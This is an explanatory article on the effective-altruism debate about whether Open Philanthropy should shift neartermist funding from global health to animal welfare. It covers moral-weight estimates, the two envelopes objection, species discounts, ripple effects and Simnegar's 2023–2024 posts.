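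Muehlhauser later called such numbers "extremely made up" and said it would not be hard to produce better ones. He also warned against using them as expected moral weights, which are averages weighted by probability. For example, the midpoint of his chicken interval on a logarithmic scale is about 0.022, a fifteenth of Rethink's median, but the average depends mostly on the high end. If his guesses are spread evenly on that scale, the average is about 3, meaning a chicken would count as much as three people, and if they follow a bell curve on it, the average is about 1,900. Grilo, who had fitted curves of this kind, found it confusing that Open Philanthropy cited this work in support of weights lower than Rethink's.

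Open Philanthropy presumably used a weight closer to the midpoint. With 0.022 in place of 0.332, McDoodles's multiple falls from about 700 to about 46, and reducing that to a fifth for the next dollar, as Oehlsen did, gives about 9. That would fit her statement that the gap was within one order of magnitude, but she never said what weight Open Philanthropy used, so the match may be a coincidence.

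Grilo also multiplied Muehlhauser's interval by Karnofsky's 2016 estimate that chicken campaigns do 10,000 times as much good if chickens and humans count equally. This gave multiples from 0.5 to 100,000. He thought such large potential multiples should have led Open Philanthropy to investigate the question thoroughly and say more about it in public.

### The $315,500 grant

Open Philanthropy did fund some research on moral weights. In 2021 it granted Rethink $315,500, partly to help it "prioritize across causes", and in 2023 it added $15,000 to make a book on the subject free to read. Rethink spent about $603,000 more on its public work on moral weights in those years, from individual donors and its own unrestricted funds, so Open Philanthropy covered about a third of the cost.

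A commenter named Will was puzzled that Open Philanthropy would fund this research to guide its grants and then write, "We don't use Rethink's moral weights." Carl Shulman replied that a funder can value research without being convinced by it. As an example, he cited a contest Open Philanthropy had sponsored for essays that might change its views on AI. The winners mostly gave reasons to treat AI as a lower priority, but he said that didn't mean the organisation had changed its mind much. He argued that when a funder is dividing very large sums, information can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars even if it shifts the division only modestly.

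Will agreed, but said his puzzle was narrower. Oehlsen's wording suggested to him that Open Philanthropy had not moved towards Rethink's numbers at all. He saw three possible explanations: the staff had not read the work closely, they had not yet changed their grants to reflect it, or they thought it badly flawed. After Shulman set out his own objections, Will concluded that the third explanation was correct. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Shulman had said he could not speak for Open Philanthropy, and Oehlsen had said only that its weights might change and that it would then consider work from many sources.

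### The two envelopes objection

Shulman's main objection is a version of the two envelopes problem, a puzzle in decision theory. One envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and someone picks one at random and may swap. If they call the amount in their own envelope 1, the other holds either 2 or a half, with equal probability. Its expected value is 1.25, so swapping looks better. But the same reasoning would have favoured swapping if they had picked the other envelope. It fails because "the amount in my envelope" is a larger sum in one case than in the other, so it can't serve as a fixed unit.

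Shulman compared an elephant with a fruit fly. On some measures, such as how many of a brain's computations a reward or punishment adjusts, the elephant scores millions of times higher. Suppose there is a 1% chance that moral value scales with such a measure, and that the ratio is one million. If the fly's value is fixed at 1, this possibility alone adds 10,000 to the elephant's expected value. If the elephant's value is fixed at 1 instead, there is only a 1% chance that the fly is worth almost nothing, so the fly's expected value is still about 99% of what the other theories give it.

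The choice of unit therefore determines whether a hypothesis with a 1% probability decides the comparison or barely affects it. If the large animal is the unit, small animals almost automatically outweigh large ones because there are so many of them. Shulman thought the same argument would let simple programs like thermostats, or single neurons, outweigh insects. He considered Rethink's conclusions "predetermined and uninformative" because it had fixed the value of humans.

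Grilo worked out the effect for chickens, which have about 1/389 as many neurons as humans. He gave a 1/12 chance to the view that welfare ranges scale with neurons, since neuron counts were one of 12 models Rethink had considered. He gave the other 11/12 to Rethink's median, which puts a human's welfare range at 3.01 times a chicken's.

With the chicken as unit: human = 389/12 + 3.01 × 11/12 ≈ 35.2, so chicken ≈ 1/35.2 ≈ 0.028

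With the human as unit: chicken = (1/389)/12 + (1/3.01) × 11/12 ≈ 0.305

The chicken counts almost 11 times as much in the second case, although the beliefs are the same in both. In McDoodles's calculation, moving from the human unit to the chicken unit lowers the multiple from about 625 to about 58, which still leaves past campaigns well ahead of GiveWell's charities. Shulman said the effect is smaller for chickens than for shrimp or flies, and he still favoured animal work at the margin.

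Grilo proposed combining the two ratios with a geometric mean, which raises each ratio to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. This gives about 4.5 to 1 whichever species is the unit, so a chicken's moral weight is about 0.22 of a human's. Shulman called this "a huge move" that needed justifying. He imagined comparing the mass of humanity with that of one person on 12 metrics, most of them per-capita measures on which the two are equal. Only total mass gives the true ratio of about 8 billion to 1, but the geometric mean of all 12 ratios is about 7 to 1.

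Grilo replied that everyone knows which metric is right for mass, whereas nobody knows which model is right for welfare. This weakens the analogy, but it does not supply the justification Shulman asked for, because a method that gives the same answer in every unit can still be wrong. The geometric mean also fails if one theory holds that chickens feel nothing, because giving that theory any weight, however small, makes the result zero.

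Another commenter suggested splitting a neartermist budget equally between the two choices of unit, which would probably mean half for animals and half for global poverty. Michael St. Jules, who had worked on Rethink's project, pointed out that there are many more than two possible units, since a funder could also fix the value of a shrimp, a plant or a laptop.

### The replies of Fischer and St. Jules

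Fischer said that his team had considered the problem at length and still thought their approach worth developing. He agreed that more neurons might make more intense pain possible, but said that more intelligence might also reduce the need for it, because a clever animal has other ways to stay out of danger. Taking all such hypotheses into account, he thought elephants and fruit flies might differ by a few orders of magnitude, but perhaps not by five or six. He wanted a method that wouldn't be "mugged" by whichever improbable theory implies the largest difference.

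Fischer's counter-hypotheses are not enough to support his argument. If the fly is the unit, a theory on which flies suffer more than elephants can reduce the elephant's value to nearly zero, but it cannot cancel the 10,000 that comes from the 1% chance. Fischer needed a reason to prefer a different unit or to consider that chance much smaller. Shulman replied that he did not think he was talking about a tiny chance.

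St. Jules argued that the chance was tiny. He put less than 0.1% on the view that value depends on how much a brain's connections change in response to reward and punishment. Those changes happen unconsciously, so blocking them would not necessarily change how a pain feels at the time. Their size probably also varies between kinds of experience, so if they determined value, people could be systematically wrong about how bad their grief is compared with their physical pain. Still, he accepted that people might give neuron-based theories more than a tiny probability even without good specific reasons, and that these theories could then dominate under some choices of unit.

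A few months later, St. Jules (2024) argued for the human unit in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*. He argued that people know from their own experience how bad pain is, and that learning the brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion does not make a headache milder. But they don't know how far other animals share whatever makes pain bad. He therefore held the human value fixed and let the animal's vary. He had been very sceptical of such comparisons until about December 2023, the month after the exchange with Shulman, and had first written some of this material for a piece arguing against them.

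Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, had described the same choice in 2018. He found that fixing the value of a human life had "essentially opposite practical implications" to fixing the value of a chicken life. He thought the human unit was more intuitive, but saw no clear principle for choosing it. So he leaned towards the unit that Rethink later used, which is another reason not to assume that Shulman's objection explains Open Philanthropy's lower weights.

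St. Jules acknowledged that the human unit doesn't remove the problem completely. If a pleasure might be worth either twice or half as much as a satisfied preference, the same puzzle arises between two human goods. He suggested doing the calculation separately for each reference point and then settling the differences by something like a parliament of moral views. He expected chickens to do fairly well under most of them. If any moral reason that applies to a human is at least half as likely to apply to a chicken, with at least a hundredth of the strength, the chicken's weight is at least 0.005, which gives a multiple of about 10 in McDoodles's calculation.

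Derek Shiller's *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (October 2024) is the fullest defence of Rethink's method. Shiller argued that the serious version of the two envelopes problem arises when someone averages across different moral theories, whereas Rethink had assumed a single one, hedonism. If all that matters is how pain feels, then whether neurons make it more intense is a factual question about chickens, and the answer doesn't change how much a pricked finger hurts a human.

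One commenter tested this with a story in which a human and an alien meet in space. Each has a companion in danger, and they can rescue only one of the two companions. The human thinks the alien companion may have a tenth as many neurons as a human (25%), the same number (50%) or ten times as many (25%). If value depends on neurons, the alien companion is worth about three humans on average, so the human wants to save it. The alien reasons the same way and wants to save the human companion. The commenter thought any rule with this result must be wrong. Defenders of the human unit found the result odd but acceptable, because the human and the alien each know only their own experience and so have different evidence.

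Shiller's argument works well if a larger brain matters only because it may feel more, but it does not rebut the view that more brain activity counts for more even when the feeling is the same. Shiller noted that Rethink had not been averaging over views of that kind, and Shulman complained in part that the project had left out moral theories that could produce very large differences between species.

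### Counting neurons

McDoodles preferred neuron counts because they are simpler and anyone can see the assumptions. On his figures for cortical neurons, a year of chicken life is worth 0.003 years of human life, about a hundredth of Rethink's median. That rate, about 300 chicken-years to one human year, sounded right to him.

With McDoodles's division corrected, the average past animal campaign did about 7 times as much good per dollar as the human grants. Oehlsen estimates that the next dollar would do a fifth as much good as the average, which lowers the multiple to 1.4. If the human grants also cost $48 per healthy year instead of $100, it falls to about 0.7, the figure McDoodles first reached by mistake. Under neuron-count weights, the next dollar would therefore do about as much good for animals as for humans.

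St. Jules had once defended neuron counts, but he came to think they were mainly useful for guessing which abilities an animal has when nobody has studied it. If a chicken can feel excruciating pain, he asked, what do humans have that would make such pain far worse for them? When someone suggested self-awareness, St. Jules doubted it, because severe pain takes up so much attention that little may be left for reflecting on oneself.

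McDoodles objected that, by this logic, two chickens would matter no more than one, since they have the same abilities. St. Jules answered that two chickens are two sufferers, whereas one person is unlikely to be suffering hundreds of times at once. He also listed other simple rules, such as treating all sentient species as equal, or giving the same grade of pain the same weight in any animal. He estimated that these would give a chicken more than a tenth of a human's moral weight, so simplicity alone does not favour counting neurons. Hearing that St. Jules had changed his mind swayed McDoodles, but he still preferred a method whose assumptions he could follow.

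The choice matters much more for smaller animals. For chickens, Rethink's median is about 130 times the ratio of chicken to human neurons. For shrimp, Fischer's later book gives a welfare range of 0.080, up from 0.031. That is about 80,000 times the neuron ratio, which is about one in a million. One Forum user has since argued that one in a million would be a reasonable best guess for shrimp. The user also thought that several organisations that fund or recommend animal charities, including Animal Charity Evaluators, treat Fischer's and Rethink's estimates as accurate to within a factor of ten.

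## Hedonism, species membership and Simnegar's 2024 follow-up

A funder could accept Rethink's figure for chickens and still put people first. It might think that pleasure and pain are a small part of what makes a life go well, or that human welfare counts for more than an equal amount of chicken welfare. In *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, Simnegar guessed that Open Philanthropy held one or both of these views, and he asked it three questions:

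1. How much weight does its theory of welfare give to pleasure and pain, as opposed to other goods?
2. Precisely how much more does it value a unit of human welfare than a unit of an animal's, just because the human is human, and how does it derive that figure?
3. How would its views have to change for it to put animals first among its neartermist causes?

Oehlsen answered none of these questions directly. She did not say how much pleasure and pain count. She said that Open Philanthropy's moral weights were lower than Rethink's, which could mean either that it thinks chickens feel less or that it thinks their feelings matter less. She came closest to answering the third question when she said she expected the allocation to change if Open Philanthropy decided to equalise returns and found large differences, but she did not say which moral views would produce a large difference.

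Simnegar suspected that Open Philanthropy might have no settled theory. Berger had once described his own "maximand", what he tries to maximise, as under-theorised. Simnegar also found two of Karnofsky's statements hard to reconcile. In 2017 Karnofsky's reflections pointed against the idea that chickens merit moral concern, and in 2018 he wrote that no evidence could justify high confidence that animals lack morally relevant consciousness. The statements are compatible, since someone can lean towards a view and still think nobody should be confident of it. But neither helps much in answering the second question, which requires a numerical estimate.

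### The argument about pleasure and pain

Simnegar's guess about the first question came from a 2021 interview in which Berger said hedonism "doesn't seem very compelling to me". Berger also thought that most plausible arguments for hedonism end up as arguments for putting farm animals first.

Rejecting hedonism can justify putting people first only if humans are also vastly more capable than chickens of enjoying other goods, such as love, knowledge and friendship. In that case, saving a child makes possible a life full of things no hen can have, which might outweigh a great deal of suffering.

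Simnegar thought the second premise was not obvious, because humans and animals would both plausibly rank "not being tortured" high among the things they want. This is a fair point against assuming that animals stop mattering if we reject hedonism. EA Forum's *Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week* (2024) lists a later post by St. Jules titled *Animals matter a lot on non-hedonistic views*. Still, a hen can want to avoid torture as much as a person does and have far fewer other wants.

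Most of Simnegar's evidence was about the first premise. He cited medical research on how people value life with severe pain:

- Extreme pain or discomfort lowers health-related quality of life by 41%.
- Nerve damage lowers it by 39% when diabetes is the cause, and by 85% in people whose back surgery has failed.
- People with cluster headaches are much more likely to be suicidal.
- Patients with chronic muscle and joint pain would accept a one-in-five chance of death for a four-in-five chance of a cure.

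If the patients in the last finding judge a gamble by its average outcome, life with the pain is worth at most 80% as much to them as life without it, so the pain takes away at least a fifth of a healthy life's value. That is far more than 0.1%, the most that pleasure and pain could contribute if giving them a low weight were enough to cancel a 1,000-fold advantage.

However, these studies don't separate how pain feels from what it stops people doing. A patient who would risk death for a cure may want to work, sleep and see friends again as much as they want relief. The findings therefore can't establish that feelings make up 41% or 20% of welfare, but they do make 0.1% very hard to believe. Even if nine-tenths of the 41% came from lost activities, the pain itself would account for about 4%.

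Simnegar also quoted Ren Springlea, who had chosen to undergo a couple of hours of "disabling" pain and found that nothing else seemed to matter. Springlea wrote that a laying hen endures hundreds of hours of such pain, and a broiler chicken about fifty. Divided among all humans, the broilers' hours would come to about 400 per person per year.

In a poll of effective altruists that Simnegar cited, most respondents would have given up years of extreme good of any kind to avoid one day of drowning in lava. Nearly a third thought no amount of happiness could compensate for it. These answers conflict with giving pain a tiny weight, but also with the assumption in Rethink's project that the worst experiences are only as bad as the best are good. Simnegar thought Open Philanthropy accepted that assumption. Oehlsen listed it among her three main uncertainties.

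His thought experiment also used lava, with hundreds of people drowning in it while one person enjoys extreme love, knowledge and friendship. Someone who gives pleasure and pain only a thousandth of the weight would have to call this world good on balance. But drowning in lava also destroys friendships, plans and everything else a person might value, so a non-hedonist can count those losses against the lava and still give the agony itself little weight.

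The philosopher Richard Chappell considered a view of this kind in *Seeking Ripple Effects* (2024). He used the name "Nietzschean Perfectionism" for the view that goods available only to psychologically complex persons matter more than creature comforts. He thought it implausibly extreme to discount agony on those grounds. He gave the view some weight, but not enough to decide the question.

### The argument about species

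Simnegar argues that no property can justify a large species discount, such as counting a human's welfare 1,000 times as much as an animal's. Whatever property is proposed, some people lack it, and almost nobody thinks that those people matter 1,000 times less.

He went through the traits usually said to make humans matter more than animals. Infants are not much more intelligent than adult chickens. Terminally ill children and people with severe mental disabilities may never become more intelligent than pigs. Some people can't speak, and others are neither creative nor dignified. As for species itself, he argued that if Danes turned out to descend from a different hominid, few people would start to care 1,000 times less about them.

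Each example removes only one property, so the argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose a being counts fully if it is either human or as intelligent as a typical human. Infants and people with disabilities qualify because they are human, and Danes of another species would qualify because of their intelligence, but chickens meet neither condition. This rule agrees with common judgment in all of Simnegar's cases. He can still object that the rule is arbitrary, and he did say something close to that. He felt more empathy for humans than for chickens, and admitted that a species discount would make his life easier, partly because it might let him eat meat. But he thought he would be drawing an arbitrary line that let him ignore a possible atrocity.

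A commenter suggested judging the relative value of human and animal lives by what people do, and thought that by this standard preventing a human's death might be worth 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as preventing an animal's. One reply was that the same test would heavily discount the lives of foreigners, and so undermine much of Open Philanthropy's global health work. Another was that people's choices are a good guide for trade-offs within their own lives, such as between income and safety, but not when the consequences fall on someone else, and that human lives would be worth nothing if judged by animals' choices.

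Simnegar also offered a version of his argument for readers who distrust philosophical theories. In this version, a donor with $5,000 can either spare 50,000 hens serious suffering for a year or give one person a lifetime of love and friendship. His figure of ten hens per dollar is cautious, since it is near the bottom of Šimčikas's range and close to the 8.2 that Oehlsen's adjustment gives. But the argument assumes that an injury hurts a chicken about a third as much as it hurts a person. That is roughly Rethink's median, so anyone who doubts the median can reject this version too.

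### How far the discounts go

Simnegar claimed that animals would still come first if pleasure and pain were only 1% of what matters, or if a unit of human welfare counted 100 times as much as an animal's. Both claims are correct if the starting multiple is 1,000, but the result changes quickly as the multiple falls. In this table, a number above 1 means animals come first.

| Starting multiple | Pleasure and pain count for 1% | 100-fold species discount | Both |
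|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (average past campaign) | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 (Simnegar's allowance for the next dollar) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 (top of Open Philanthropy's range) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The middle row matters most because he was asking where new money should go. In that row, either discount alone makes spending on animals only as cost-effective as spending on people, so his claim that neither discount is enough holds only for past campaigns.

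He acknowledged that the discounts could combine. In his example, a 1% weight on pleasure and pain and a tenfold species discount together cancel the multiple of 1,000. Fischer thought the choice of welfare theory would probably change the comparison by less than a factor of ten. A tenfold discount reduces a multiple of 1,000 to 100, but eliminates a tenfold advantage. Open Philanthropy's estimate may already have included such discounts, so applying them again could count them twice. Answers to the first two questions would have shown whether the estimate included them.

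The 1% here is a share of welfare, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the probability that hedonism is true. AGB, a Forum user, argued in *Multiplier Arguments are often flawed* (2024) that the cases in which an option is especially valuable tend to be the ones in which it beats its rival. Suppose two moral views are equally likely. On the first, an animal grant is worth 1,000 and a human grant 1, and on the second the values are reversed. Multiplying the first view's ratio by its 50% probability makes the animal grant look 500 times better, although the two grants are equally good on average. AGB was much less confident about how the point applies to animals and global health than about the point itself.

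### The marginal $100 million

From 7 to 13 October 2024, the Forum debated whether an extra $100 million would be better spent on animal welfare than on global health. The announcement cited Simnegar's 2023 post as an earlier round of the discussion. It also mentioned loose evidence that the post and other Forum discussions had moved people towards favouring animal welfare.

Simnegar published his follow-up on 9 October. The EA Forum page for the debate lists it as *The Marginal $100m Would Be Far Better Spent on Animal Welfare Than Global Health*. This is a narrower claim than his 2023 proposal to give animals most of the neartermist budget. In February 2026 the follow-up had 79 points, compared with more than 500 for the 2023 post.

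In *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, Simnegar repeated his three questions word for word. He stressed that most of his critics still favoured animals at the margin. He still could not see why Open Philanthropy gave so much more to people if the difference was within its margin of error. He also saw a large gap between Open Philanthropy's allocation and what the community wanted.

The debate week gave some support to that last claim. Users rated their agreement from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement). The 564 votes averaged 0.70, and the 146 people who explained their votes averaged 0.72. This is a much better measure of Forum opinion than the 28 people who had marked the 2023 post as most valuable, but it isn't a random sample. In *weeatquince's Quick takes*, weeatquince thought that people working on animal welfare had more reason to post that week because their field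 felt so short of money. Votes were also public. In *Richard Y Chappell's Quick takes*, Chappell (2024) admitted feeling slightly uncomfortable placing himself on the animal side, because he thought of himself as more of a global health person.

The rules allowed the money to be spent over any period, which made the proposition easier to agree with. One voter who strongly agreed would have strongly disagreed if the money had to be spent within two years, because existing animal groups could not use it well that fast. The announcement cited an estimate that donors give $91 million a year to farm animal advocacy in the United States. An extra $100 million would be an enormous change for the groups receiving it, though a marginal one for Open Philanthropy.

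### Ripple effects

The main new objection in the follow-up came from Chappell, who had first raised it in the comments on the 2023 post. He thought it might be a mistake to call global health work "neartermist". A healthy person works, raises children and contributes to an economy, and some of those benefits compound for generations, while an animal spared from a cage doesn't pass the benefit on. Chappell suggested treating global health as a reliable way to improve the long-term future, with less risk of backfiring than more speculative projects.

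Fischer replied that Rethink's modelling had left out ripple effects, but that spending on chickens did well in it for anyone who wanted to do good robustly. He said the long-term benefits of global health would have to be very large to change that, and that he had found it difficult to make that case himself. By "robust", Fischer meant that spending on chickens looks good under many theories of how to make decisions under risk, while Chappell meant that global health is especially likely to do some immediate good and unlikely to prove harmful later. Chappell was right that a model without ripple effects can't show that they are small, but he didn't estimate their size either, so Fischer had no figure to compare with the estimates for chickens.

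In *Seeking Ripple Effects*, Chappell separated three aims. He thought animal welfare was clearly the better cause for reducing suffering, and global health clearly better for reliably building human capacity. For the third aim, backing long shots that might have an enormous effect, he thought animals might beat ordinary global health charities, because work such as developing lab-grown meat could change people's attitudes before advanced AI fixes humanity's values in place. He considered this unlikely but worth a bet, so he voted for animals despite being the main defender of ripple effects.

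Simnegar answered much as he had answered McDoodles in 2023. He argued that growth in population and income has even larger effects on animals, so it may not be good overall. The number of farmed fish had risen nearly tenfold since 1990, and Brian Tomasik, who writes about wild animal suffering, had estimated that each dollar given to the Against Malaria Foundation prevents 10,000 years of invertebrate life. More humane slaughter seemed safer to Simnegar because it has little effect on how many animals live.

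He also borrowed two arguments that accept Chappell's aim. Grilo had pointed out that explicitly long-term work, such as research on global priorities or improving how institutions make decisions, seems to have better ripple effects than GiveWell's top charities. Simnegar added that GiveWell looks for the cheapest immediate benefits, so it would be surprising if the same charities also had the best effects on the distant future. Rohin Shah had argued that a funder that really wanted ripple effects would choose people by their future ability to contribute, which would probably mean dropping programs for the very poorest. It would also spend more on education, and would either stop focusing on infant deaths or start trying to raise birth rates. These arguments show that ripple effects are a poor defence of the grants Open Philanthropy was actually making, though not that animals should come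 first.

### Nick's objection about growth

A commenter called Nick upvoted the follow-up, then changed his vote because he found the passage about growth "pretty chilling". Economic growth is the best known way out of mass poverty, so he asked whether Simnegar would keep billions of people poor to spare animals. He also thought the argument unfair, because rich countries had caused most of the damage to animals and the climate while growing rich, and their citizens were now questioning whether poor countries should follow. He did not object to the conclusion, and liked the simpler argument that animals should get the next $100 million because so few people fund them.

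Simnegar answered that growth is obviously very good for people. He would bet that it is also good overall, counting animals and the far future, but with much less certainty. The $100 million was about 0.02% of annual giving in the United States, and if the debate had been about trillions, he would have wanted much of the money to fight poverty. On fairness, he compared animal grants to climate grants, which also address harm done mainly by rich countries and which few people consider unfair to the poor.

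He then asked Nick to imagine that for every dollar of world output, someone was being tortured. Growth would be bad in that case, so some amount of suffering must be enough to make it bad. Simnegar did not think it obvious that the suffering of farmed animals today is below that amount. His example shows that a threshold exists, but it gives no reason to think that the world is near it.

Nick was not persuaded. He denied that growth has to bring factory farming, since rich countries could make aid conditional on avoiding it and local movements could resist it. He also thought that anyone willing to hold back people worse off than themselves for the sake of animals should first make large sacrifices of their own. Simnegar needed doubts about growth only to answer Chappell, so he could have avoided most of this dispute by using Grilo's and Shah's arguments instead.

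### Simnegar's views since 2024

By 2026 Simnegar was a researcher at the hedge fund Walleye Capital and still donating from his earnings. In comments on the Forum he continued to argue that the most cost-effective near-term work is on animals, but he had become less sure about the campaigns at the centre of his 2023 post. He agreed that the best argument against cage-free campaigns is their uncertain effect on wild animals, the same kind of doubt he had raised about global health.

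He had moved most of his animal giving to invertebrates and named the Shrimp Welfare Project, the Insect Institute and Arthropoda as recipients. He was "deeply uncertain" about moral weights, but gave more credence than Grilo did to models in which having few neurons makes little difference to how much an animal can suffer.

He was still glad when other people gave to chicken campaigns, even though he accepted that their total effect might be good or bad. He felt a special duty to hens because he had once contributed to their suffering and because factory farming would not exist without humans. He compared the situation to punching someone who then falls onto a bystander. He thought both would deserve compensation, but that the person he punched would come first unless the bystander's injury was much worse.
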